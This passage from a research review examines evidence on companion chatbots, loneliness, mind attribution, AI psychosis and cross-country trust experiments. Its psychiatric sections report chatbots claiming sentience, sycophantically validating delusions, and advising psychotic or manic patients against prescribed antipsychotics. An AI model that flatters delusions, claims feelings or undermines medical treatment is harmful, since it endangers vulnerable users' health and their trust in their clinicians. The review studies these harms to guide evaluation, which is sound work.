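| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | Nothing | Isolation predicted later chatbot use, and use predicted later isolation |

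In their trial, Fang and colleagues asked every participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants used either text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could have caused the fall.

The first version of the paper by Fang and colleagues, from March 2025, reported that voice users were slightly less lonely at the end than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. This comparison is risky because people chatted longer with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day) than by text (4.4 minutes), so matching them on time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

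Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the first version, daily use had a coefficient of 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing with people and 0.10 for emotional dependence on the chatbot, after controlling for each person's starting level. Guingrich and Graziano describe effects of this size as small. For comparison, the coefficient for loneliness at the start of the study was 0.88.

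Heavy use may not have caused even these small differences, because the trial didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. Controlling for initial loneliness helps, but it doesn't account for later events. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, she might have chatted more and felt lonelier without either causing the other. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours a day, since its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

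Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial gives stronger evidence about cause because it had a comparison group without a chatbot. It found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The chatbot did seem to increase the wish for company. After one week, Replika users' wish for company averaged 1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.46 for people who played word games. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant after three. The higher scores could mean that the chatbot encouraged people to seek company or left them wanting something better.

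The study also gives little support to the fear that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. In a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 62 per cent of respondents in the word-game group said they had kept playing, compared with 22 per cent of those in the Replika group who said they had kept using the app. But the researchers assigned these activities, and people who seek out a companion app may find it much harder to stop using it.

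Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and the chatbot did no better than the journal. So a chatbot might do harm by replacing time with other people, even if talking to it isn't harmful in itself.

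Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey is the best evidence about long-term ordinary use. At any given time, between 26 and 30 per cent of participants used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

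The order of events makes a one-way link less likely, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause isolation. A slowly worsening depression could increase both chatbot use and isolation. Folk told 404 Media that he would avoid calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives might explain it. The analyses were exploratory. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

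The result also depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says this is because social connection is more stable and so harder to shift. That may be part of the reason, but social connection still tended to fall within four months of a breakup. If chatbot use does reduce social connection, the effect is probably smaller than that of a breakup.

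### Does the effect differ for lonely people?

None of the results so far show that chatbots affect lonely people differently. Lonely users generally end a study lonelier than other users, but they also start it lonelier. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 4, lonely users go from 3.2 to 3.1 and other users go from 1.8 to 1.7. The lonely users are still far lonelier at the end, but loneliness fell by 0.1 in both groups. Similarly, Fang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.88 for starting loneliness mainly shows that lonely people tend to stay lonely.

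Guingrich and Graziano directly compared a more vulnerable group of 31 of the 78 Replika users with a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. They asked everyone how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social interactions and close relationships, then calculated how far each answer was from neutral, so "moderately harmful" and "moderately helpful" both count as 2.

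The two groups didn't differ significantly. But a comparison of groups this small would usually miss a difference of less than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. People also may not notice how a chatbot is affecting their relationships. The more participants anthropomorphized Replika, the more they said it had helped them socially, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. But their scores on a separate social health scale weren't significantly related to anthropomorphism.

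The best evidence of a difference between users comes from a study of 1,131 people who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in. This association was strongest for those who mainly wanted companionship. Across the whole sample, heavier use seemed at first to be associated with higher well-being, so looking only at the average would have missed the problem.

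This is a correlation, and unhappy people with few friends may have more reason to use the app heavily. It also concerns the size of people's social networks, not how lonely they feel. There is even less evidence about severe loneliness. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and that research on this is urgent.

### Choosing test users by loneliness

Loneliness poorly predicts who will see a mind in a chatbot. If the correlation is 0.03, someone in the lonelier half of a sample has about a 51 per cent chance of being in the top half for mind attribution. The wish for company has a correlation of 0.40, so someone in the top half for that wish has about a 63 per cent chance. A team studying mind attribution should therefore ask Guingrich and Graziano's three questions about the wish for company, which take less than a minute, instead of measuring loneliness.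 It should ask them shortly before the conversation, because the answers can change within days.

Loneliness is a better basis for testing long-term harm. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that people are more likely to turn to chatbots when they feel isolated, so a companion app will probably have a higher share of lonely users than a random sample of adults would. A test that leaves out lonely people would miss many of the app's users, even if the app affects them no differently from anyone else.

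A description of these users should include a loneliness score, a count of the people they can confide in and, if there is room for a longer questionnaire, a measure of attachment style. Loneliness correlates with autistic traits, so a difference between lonely and other users may not be due to loneliness.

The team should also look at how people use the product instead of relying on the reason they give for using it. Just under 12 per cent of the Character.AI users said companionship was their main reason, but slightly over half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In the chats that 244 of the users donated, more than 80 per cent of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support. Recruiting only people who say they want a companion would miss most of those who treat the chatbot as a companion.

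To find out whether a product affects lonely people differently, a team has to test both lonely and non-lonely users and compare how much each group changes. If 400 people are enough to detect the product's average effect, detecting a difference of the same size between its effects on the two groups takes about 1,600 people, half of them lonely. A team that can't recruit that many people can still test lonely users alone, randomly assigning some of them to a different activity. That would show whether the product harms lonely users, but not whether it harms them more than others.

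## Psychiatric status

Some people have reportedly become psychotic while using chatbots. Some psychiatric conditions may lead people to see more of a mind in a chatbot, in a way that harms them, but there is little evidence for this explanation. Psychologists have measured how psychiatric traits relate to seeing minds in robots, trees and dead people, but these studies didn't include chatbots. Psychiatrists have described patients whose psychosis worsened while they used a chatbot, but the studies of hospital records didn't measure how much of a mind those patients saw in it.

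### Psychiatric traits and seeing minds

In 2011, Kurt Gray, Daniel Wegner and two colleagues published a study of how autistic traits, psychopathic traits (such as callousness) and schizotypy relate to the perception of agency and experience. Schizotypy is a milder form of features found in schizophrenia, such as odd beliefs and suspiciousness. The researchers measured all three in the general population and did not compare patients with healthy people.

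According to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology* (2011), each set of traits had its own pattern. People with more schizotypal traits saw more agency and experience in things that most people consider mindless, such as trees. People with more autistic traits saw less agency in adult humans. People with more psychopathic traits saw less experience in adults, children and animals. The schizotypy result is the most relevant to chatbots because it is the only one about seeing minds where other people don't.

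Buck, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Differential patterns in mind perception in subclinical paranoia*, give an idea of how strong such links are. They appear to have used the 2011 paper's survey, since they refer readers to that paper for the results on schizotypy. They analysed answers from 845 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated several characters, including a man, a baby, a robot, a tree and God, on six capacities, three for agency (such as self-control) and three for experience (such as hunger).

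People with more paranoid thoughts saw slightly less mind in men (a correlation of −0.20) and slightly more in robots (0.14). After the researchers controlled for schizotypy, the correlation for robots fell to 0.09, and those for trees and the dead were no longer significant. These links are weak, as a correlation of 0.14 means that someone in the more paranoid half of the sample has about a 54 per cent chance of being in the half that sees more mind in robots.

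Careless answers could explain even that. People who click near the middle of every scale will give robots too much mind and humans too little. They will also get a high paranoia score, because most people report few paranoid thoughts. Buck and colleagues considered this but argued that careless answering wouldn't produce another of their findings, that seeing less mind in humans partly accounted for paranoid people's lower empathy. But it could, if most people rate themselves as fairly empathic and careless people again answer near the middle.

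The attention check was also very lenient. It excluded only people who strongly agreed with all three unlikely statements, such as "I believe I can fly". It would therefore exclude less than 1 per cent of people who answered at random on a five-point scale.

The one replication on record is hard to interpret. Tharp, Holtzman and Eadeh (2017) tested 180 people and reported in *Mind Perception and Individual Differences* that their results for the three sets of traits were consistent with the 2011 study. The entry *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology* in FORRT's replication database lists this as a success, based on the abstract. But *The Relationships Between Mind Perception and Personality Traits* (Tharp and Holtzman, 2015), an earlier thesis that apparently covers the same 180 people, says that the 2011 results "were not entirely replicated".

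Both descriptions could be fair if some of the results held up and others did not. A study with a sample of 180 has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it would probably miss a few effects even if every original finding were true. The thesis also found that agreeableness, an ordinary personality trait, explained more of the variation in mind perception than any of the three psychiatric traits. Less agreeable people saw less mind in both living and non-living things.

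The schizotypy result may not extend to people who have a psychotic illness. Lisøy, Biegler and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing minds*, showed people five-second displays of moving dots and asked whether one dot was chasing another. Among 300 people from the general population, those who reported more psychotic-like experiences more often saw a chase that wasn't there. But 26 patients with psychosis performed about as well as a matched comparison group. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and treatment may have changed how some of them performed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tendency slightly raised in suspicious or eccentric people must be greatly raised in patients.

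### Autistic traits

The 2011 study's finding was about adult humans, so it doesn't show that autistic people anthropomorphize less in general. Someone can see less agency than usual in her colleagues and more than usual in her laptop. *Relationship between autism and mind perception of selves, others, and toy objects* found in two samples of adults and a meta-analysis that people with more autistic traits saw less mind in other adults and in themselves. Yet Au (2021) reports in *Autistic Disposition and Mind Perception of the Selves, Others, and Toy Objects* that they saw more mind in toys.

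*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* (2024) reports a survey of 685 Chinese adults, who completed a short questionnaire on autistic traits and the nine-item Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which asks about everyday devices such as computers and smartphones, among other things. Adults with more autistic traits scored slightly higher on anthropomorphism overall (r = 0.12).

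The two parts of the questionnaire that make up that total gave different results. Autistic traits had a correlation of 0.27 with how much people anthropomorphize now, and practically none (−0.01) with how much they remembered doing so as children. The first correlation is the relevant one for evaluators studying adult users of a chatbot.

The correlation of 0.27 may be too low, because the short autism questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.32 among the adults, and low reliability weakens correlations. In a subgroup of 254 students who also completed a longer questionnaire with a reliability of 0.90, the correlation was 0.46. A rough correction for measurement error raises the correlations to about 0.54 for the short questionnaire and 0.55 for the long one. Some people may be more willing than others to agree with odd statements about themselves, which would inflate both figures. But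 neither result supports the idea that adults with more autistic traits anthropomorphize less.

Loneliness doesn't fully explain the link between autistic traits and anthropomorphism. Lonelier adults anthropomorphized more, and adults with more autistic traits were lonelier, but the link remained when the researchers controlled for social connection.

Among 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14, autistic traits had no significant correlation with present anthropomorphism (0.04). A group of that size would probably have revealed a correlation as strong as the 0.27 found in adults. The researchers suggest that people with more autistic traits may develop anthropomorphism later or keep it for longer, but they can't rule out a problem with the measures. For example, the adults reported their own autistic traits, while parents reported the adolescents'.

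In psychology experiments, however, autistic people are less likely than others to describe animated triangles as having thoughts and feelings when the triangles seem to tease or chase each other. The 2024 paper distinguishes this from a spontaneous tendency to anthropomorphize, because the animations test whether a typical social cue makes a person think of a mind. A chatbot that writes "I understand how you feel" gives many typical cues, but in words rather than movement, so neither kind of study can replace a study of chatbots. Until one exists, a team has no good reason to assume that autistic users are less likely than others to see a mind in its product.

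### AI psychosis in hospital records

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its main symptoms include delusions (beliefs that don't change when the evidence goes against them) and hallucinations. AI psychosis is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) notes that accounts of it mention delusions much more often than hallucinations. This definition leaves the cause open, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

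The largest study of patients in the United States is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched for words related to AI in notes on 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard irrelevant matches.

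That left 73 patients. The notes on 28 described chatbot use that had made their psychosis worse, which the researchers classed as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users and 8 of the 28 who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but clinicians also tend to take a fuller history from someone they are seeing for the first time. If they ask new patients about AI use more often than they ask patients they already know, first episodes will be overrepresented among the recorded cases of AI psychosis.

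Patients in a first psychotic episode had not necessarily been well before it. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Even if all 11 of the other patients had such a history, at least 14 of the 17 must have taken medication before the episode, unless the records counted medication for the episode itself.

The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case. In 18 cases, they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion, and in only three, the chatbot had apparently set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fitted no category. They put no cases in a further category, for delusions that patient and chatbot develop together over many exchanges. But they read clinicians' notes, not the conversations, so they would have had trouble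 recognizing such a case.

A study of Danish psychiatric records by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard found 38 patients whose notes described harmful effects of chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the most common of these effects were delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Not all 38 are therefore cases of AI psychosis, and the figure isn't directly comparable with Vanderbilt's 28 because the two studies counted different things. Both studies also miss any patient who didn't mention a chatbot or whose clinician didn't record it.

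### Why 0.013 per cent and 0.07 per cent can't be compared

Vanderbilt's 28 cases are 0.013 per cent of the patients in the study. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but OpenAI's is about five times higher, and neither would be much evidence for the other even if they matched.

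| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.013% | 0.07% |
| Out of | Everyone receiving mental health care at one medical centre | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week |
| Period | About 40 months | One week |
| What counted | Diagnosed psychosis that chatbot use had worsened, according to clinical notes | Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania |

Vanderbilt's denominator includes people in treatment for any mental health problem, most of whom were presumably never at much risk of psychosis. It also includes people who have never used a chatbot. If 5 per cent of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26 per cent of those patients, 20 times the published figure.

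The difference in period matters because a weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer time. The share for a whole year could be anywhere from 0.07 per cent, if the same users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if they are different users each week and the user base stays the same size.

The definitions differ most of all. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years might tell ChatGPT that his neighbours are sending him threats through the radiator. He might well count towards OpenAI's figure, even if the chatbot responded perfectly and he logged off feeling calmer. He wouldn't count towards Vanderbilt's, because the chatbot made nothing worse. A woman whose delusions grew over months of conversation could also count towards OpenAI's figure, but not towards Vanderbilt's if she never saw a doctor.

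OpenAI's percentage still gives a rough idea of how many people in this state talk to a very popular chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*) put the number at 560,000 a week and note that it depends on an automated analysis. Neither figure shows whether psychosis is more common among chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots.

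### What delusional users and their chatbots wrote

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from chatbot use. The hospital studies did not have the conversations. Some of the 19 responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which runs a support community for people harmed by AI. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

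The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 things a message might contain, such as a claim to be sentient, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model check every message against them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. Its kappa was 0.57, slightly lower than the 0.61 among the human raters.

By this count, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot implied or claimed that it was sentient, and in 37.5 per cent it attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. All 19 users at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient.

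This is the closest thing to a measure of mind attribution in the clinical evidence, but it has no comparison group. The logs average more than 20,000 messages per person, counting both sides, and a single remark was enough for a user to be counted among the 19. Many ordinary heavy users might also write something similar over that many messages. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample can't show how often people who treat a chatbot as sentient stay well.

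The delusions were not always about the chatbot's mind. AI sentience was a notable theme in nine of the logs, and pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, were a theme in nine. In the Vanderbilt study, AI was the subject of the delusion in only six of the 28 cases. Someone who believes he has overturned physics may value a chatbot as a brilliant research assistant without caring much whether it feels anything.

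When users attribute a mind to a chatbot, they seem to draw out replies that confirm it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a user treated it as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after messages that didn't. Romance might keep people talking, but people who are in love with a chatbot already have their own reasons to continue. The paper gives the number of users who expressed romantic interest as both 15 and 19, so its smaller numbers call for some caution.

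### Two patients

Shah and Morrin's report is unusual because they had both a transcript and the patient's own account. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He became euphoric and talked rapidly. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. After about a week, his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department in London.

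He had been talking to GPT-4o for much of that week. The transcript begins after he took the drugs, with him asking about magic mushrooms and how they could unleash his potential. As his ideas grew, the chatbot mostly went along with them. When he asked if he had "completed life", its answers included "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It also suggested ways to promote his revelations to the public.

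The chatbot sensibly told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But when he asked what mania was, it reassured him that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. Doctors at the hospital prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and the chatbot discouraged him from taking it. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

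Doctors then detained him under mental health law. In hospital he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan banned ChatGPT. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas receded, though he later spent six more weeks in a private hospital. His improvement can't show that the chatbot had been making him ill, because he was also getting medication, sleep and therapy, and was no longer using drugs. Shah and Morrin consider his drug use the more likely cause, and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. There is much better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, including its advice in the transcript and his explanation for refusing the medicine.

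The patient later wrote that he trusted AI because it had been reliable at home and at work for several years. He began to feel attached to the chatbot only later, during the long conversation, when he also stopped listening to his family, friends and doctors.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose case seems to have gone differently. He was already in treatment for a first psychotic episode when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. He called it Noah and described it as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His clinicians, who had been puzzled that the drug was doing so little, moved him to monthly injections, taught him how chatbots work and agreed limits on his use. His delusions became less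 intense over about three months.

The younger man clearly saw something like a person in the chatbot, and the older man may have too. But both were harmed because they believed a chatbot that advised them against a medicine they needed, and clinicians can describe that harm without settling whether either man saw the chatbot as something like a person.

### Rival explanations

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, is the explanation that gets the most attention, but it can be at most part of the answer. If a user claims to have created a parallel universe, a sycophantic chatbot will help develop the idea, whereas a friend would probably look worried. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research which found that popular models validate users 50 per cent more than humans do, and the transcripts show a lot of agreement. But a sycophantic model flatters nearly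 everyone, and very few of its users become psychotic.

Prior illness could explain many cases, with the chatbot contributing little. Psychotic disorders often begin in early adulthood, when many people also use chatbots, so some people will fall ill during a period of heavy use by coincidence. The illness may also cause the use. Someone who is becoming manic has racing thoughts and a lot of energy, and may turn to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

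Delusions have also long incorporated the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on the "influencing machine", a delusion in which patients believed that a device was acting on them, in some versions through invisible wires connected to the bed. The 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study who had delusions involving AI but no documented use of a chatbot are a modern counterpart. AI can evidently feature in a psychosis even when chatbot use did not contribute to it.

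Sleep loss is another plausible cause. Besides the man who slept five hours in six nights, Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had been talking to a chatbot at length, but she was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant. A chatbot could contribute by keeping someone awake, whatever the content of its replies. But mania also reduces sleep, so a doctor who sees the patient a week later can't easily tell which came first.

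Isolation raises the same difficulty. An isolated person has nobody to question a strange idea, but withdrawal from other people is also a common early sign of psychosis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms of chatbots, and says they may precede a marked deterioration. They could cause the deterioration or be its first symptoms.

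The records suggest a combination of these explanations. Vanderbilt's reviewers judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off symptoms in a healthy person in 3. They relied on other people's notes, but their classification fits both case reports, in which something else was already wrong. On present evidence, it is more likely that chatbots worsen some people's psychosis than that they often cause it in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

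Mind attribution might contribute to any of this. Olisaeloka and colleagues include it in their proposed mechanism and write that people with mental health problems are more vulnerable to it. But their paper analyses no data of its own, and the weak correlations with trees and robots are poor evidence for that claim.

### A study that would connect the two kinds of evidence

A psychiatric service for people in early psychosis could supply much of the missing evidence. Clinicians would ask every new patient who uses a chatbot to rate its agency and experience, as in the surveys of robots and trees, and to say how much they trust it. They would also record sleep, drug use and hours of chatbot use, and ask permission to see the chat logs. They would follow the patients for several months and compare those who got worse with those who didn't.

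Patients have to rate the chatbot early, because those who have already developed a delusion about it will give it a high score. It is just as important to include patients who use chatbots without getting worse, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether seeing a mind in a chatbot predicts harm or is merely common among daily users. Vanderbilt's 17 ordinary users show that such patients exist.

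A company can't wait for this study before testing its product, and it doesn't need to. Whatever the underlying cause, a chatbot shouldn't tell someone who hasn't slept for days that he isn't ill, or encourage a patient to stop taking an antipsychotic. Testers can check for both in conversations with simulated users, without knowing how much of a mind real users would attribute to the chatbot. They shouldn't limit these checks to people with a known psychotic illness. The man in the emergency department had no psychiatric history, so a safeguard that depended on a diagnosis would have missed him.

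## Country differences, and whether human-likeness brings trust

People in some countries rate the same chatbot as much more human-like than people in other countries do. There is only weak evidence that this leads them to trust it more, and so face more risk. Experiments that make a chatbot seem more human usually change trust only slightly or not at all.

### The gap between countries

In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4o from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). Ratings averaged 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This 0.69-point gap is larger than the half-point difference between ages 20 and 48 in the same study.

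The researchers identified these two clusters only after seeing the data, which somewhat exaggerates the gap between them. But if all ten countries had the same true average, sorting them into a top six and a bottom four would typically produce a gap of only about 0.2, given samples of 100 people per country (200 in the United States). So the difference in ratings is probably real. Its cause is less clear. Countries that are culturally further from the United States tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.52), but with only ten countries this wasn't statistically significant.

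One possible cause, unrelated to chatbots, is that people in different countries use rating scales differently. Some people prefer the ends of a scale, some prefer the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Comparing averages across countries assumes that people everywhere use the scale in the same way. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, raised this objection to a study that linked people's reports of love to how modern their country was.

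Suppose that in each of two countries, 70 per cent of people find a chatbot more human than machine, 15 per cent find it more machine than human, and 15 per cent can't decide. Everyone with an opinion chooses 5 or 1 in the first country, and 4 or 2 in the second. The averages are 4.10 and 3.55, a gap of 0.55, although opinions in the two countries are the same. Real answering habits are less extreme, so they probably don't explain the whole 0.69 gap, but they could explain a good part of it.

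It is hard to say which countries' averages these habits would raise. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that in the United States, African Americans and Latinos tend to choose the extremes of five-point scales, while Asian Americans tend to choose the middle. Similar habits in Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and South Korea would widen the gap in the direction that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found. But ethnic groups in one country are a poor guide to other countries, and *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* gives Americans, who are in the cluster with lower ratings, as an example of people who may favour the endpoints.

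Translation can't be the whole explanation either, because Nigerians and Americans both took the survey in English and fell into different clusters. An evaluator comparing countries could also ask everyone to rate the same two transcripts, one from an automated phone menu and one from a chatty person. If Indonesians rate the phone menu higher than Germans do, at least some of the gap in their AI ratings probably comes from how they use the scale.

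### Making the chatbot more human-like

Random assignment within each country avoids most of this problem, since people with the same habits rate every version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this in their Study 2, with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two things about GPT-4o, which gave four versions with about 600 people each.

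The chatbot varied in design and sociability. The human-like design had a human emoji and a local name (Alex in English), used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

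Each change alone raised the human-likeness rating by about 0.2 points, and both together raised it by 0.39. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. People sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one. Some of those extra messages may be polite answers to its follow-up questions.

The combined effect on human-likeness was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. That doesn't show that the countries differ. Even if the true effect were the same everywhere, a comparison with about 100 people per version would detect it only about 60 per cent of the time, so we would expect non-significant results in two or three of the six countries.

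Trust did not rise with human-likeness. In the trust game, participants decided how many of their 100 points to send to the chatbot. The points they sent were tripled, and participants gained only if the chatbot returned more than a third of the tripled amount. The average amounts sent to the most and least human-like versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations.

A difference can be non-significant because the study was too small to detect it, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a set limit. They set the limit at 0.20 standard deviations, and all the versions passed. If the standard deviation was 30 points, for example, the test ruled out differences of more than 6 points.

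This is good evidence that these changes had little effect on trust in this game, but weaker evidence about human-likeness in general, because the changes raised it by only about a third of a standard deviation. A chatbot that seemed far more human might still have earned more points. The warning that the chatbot would try to maximize its own points may also have made people cautious, whichever version they used.

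### Brazil and Japan

The average across countries could hide opposite effects. If a human-like design raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations in Brazil, lowered it by the same amount in Japan and had no effect in the other four countries, the pooled effect would be zero and the equivalence test would probably pass.

Some of the effects were opposite in Brazil and Japan. Brazilians who used more human-like versions of the chatbot said they trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who used the version with a human-like design but an unsociable manner reported less of all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are more familiar with human-like machines, so they expect more and are quicker to notice when one seems fake. Alternatively, slang and emojis from an otherwise businesslike chatbot may seem rude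 or careless in Japanese.

Neither explanation is worth much until someone replicates the result. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. They made 108 comparisons (three on each of six outcomes in each of six countries), and about five would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The drop in trust in Japan also appeared in what people said, not in the points they sent.

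With about 100 people per version, each country's sample had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, but would usually miss a difference of 0.20. It was also too small to show that there was no effect, because the margin of error was wider than the 0.20 limit. A country would have failed the equivalence test even if its two groups had sent the same average amount. To detect a change of 0.20 standard deviations in trust in Japan after introducing a new persona, a team needs about 800 Japanese participants, half using the old version.

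### Other experiments on trust

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found a similar result with text chatbots that give financial advice. They randomly assigned 1,256 people, mostly Americans, to one of eight versions of an investment adviser. The adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, was named David or identified by a code, and wrote in a friendly or a mechanical style. The friendly style made the adviser seem more human, the human photo had a smaller effect, and the name had no effect. None of the three significantly changed how competent and reliable people thought the adviser was (cognitive trust) or how much they felt it cared (affective trust).

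Adding a voice had a more mixed effect in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024). Participants were 2,165 Americans who clicked through 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The voice raised ratings of human-likeness by less than a point on a 25-point scale, and people who heard it rated the answers as more accurate. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and were no less inclined to check its answers elsewhere. Google Research reports that a voice again raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy in a follow-up with 1,530 people, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

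A smaller study, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why people can find a chatbot more human-like without trusting it much more. The study varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. On seven-point scales, participants rated the warmest version 1.31 points higher than the coldest for human-likeness but only 0.60 points higher for trust. They rated the most competent version 2.31 points higher than the least competent for trust, but competence had no significant effect on human-likeness ratings.

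| Study | What changed | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Design and sociability | Rose | No difference in points sent |
| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and style | Rose | No significant difference in ratings |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice added to text | Rose slightly | Answers seemed more accurate, but overall trustworthiness didn't change |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth | Rose | Rose slightly |
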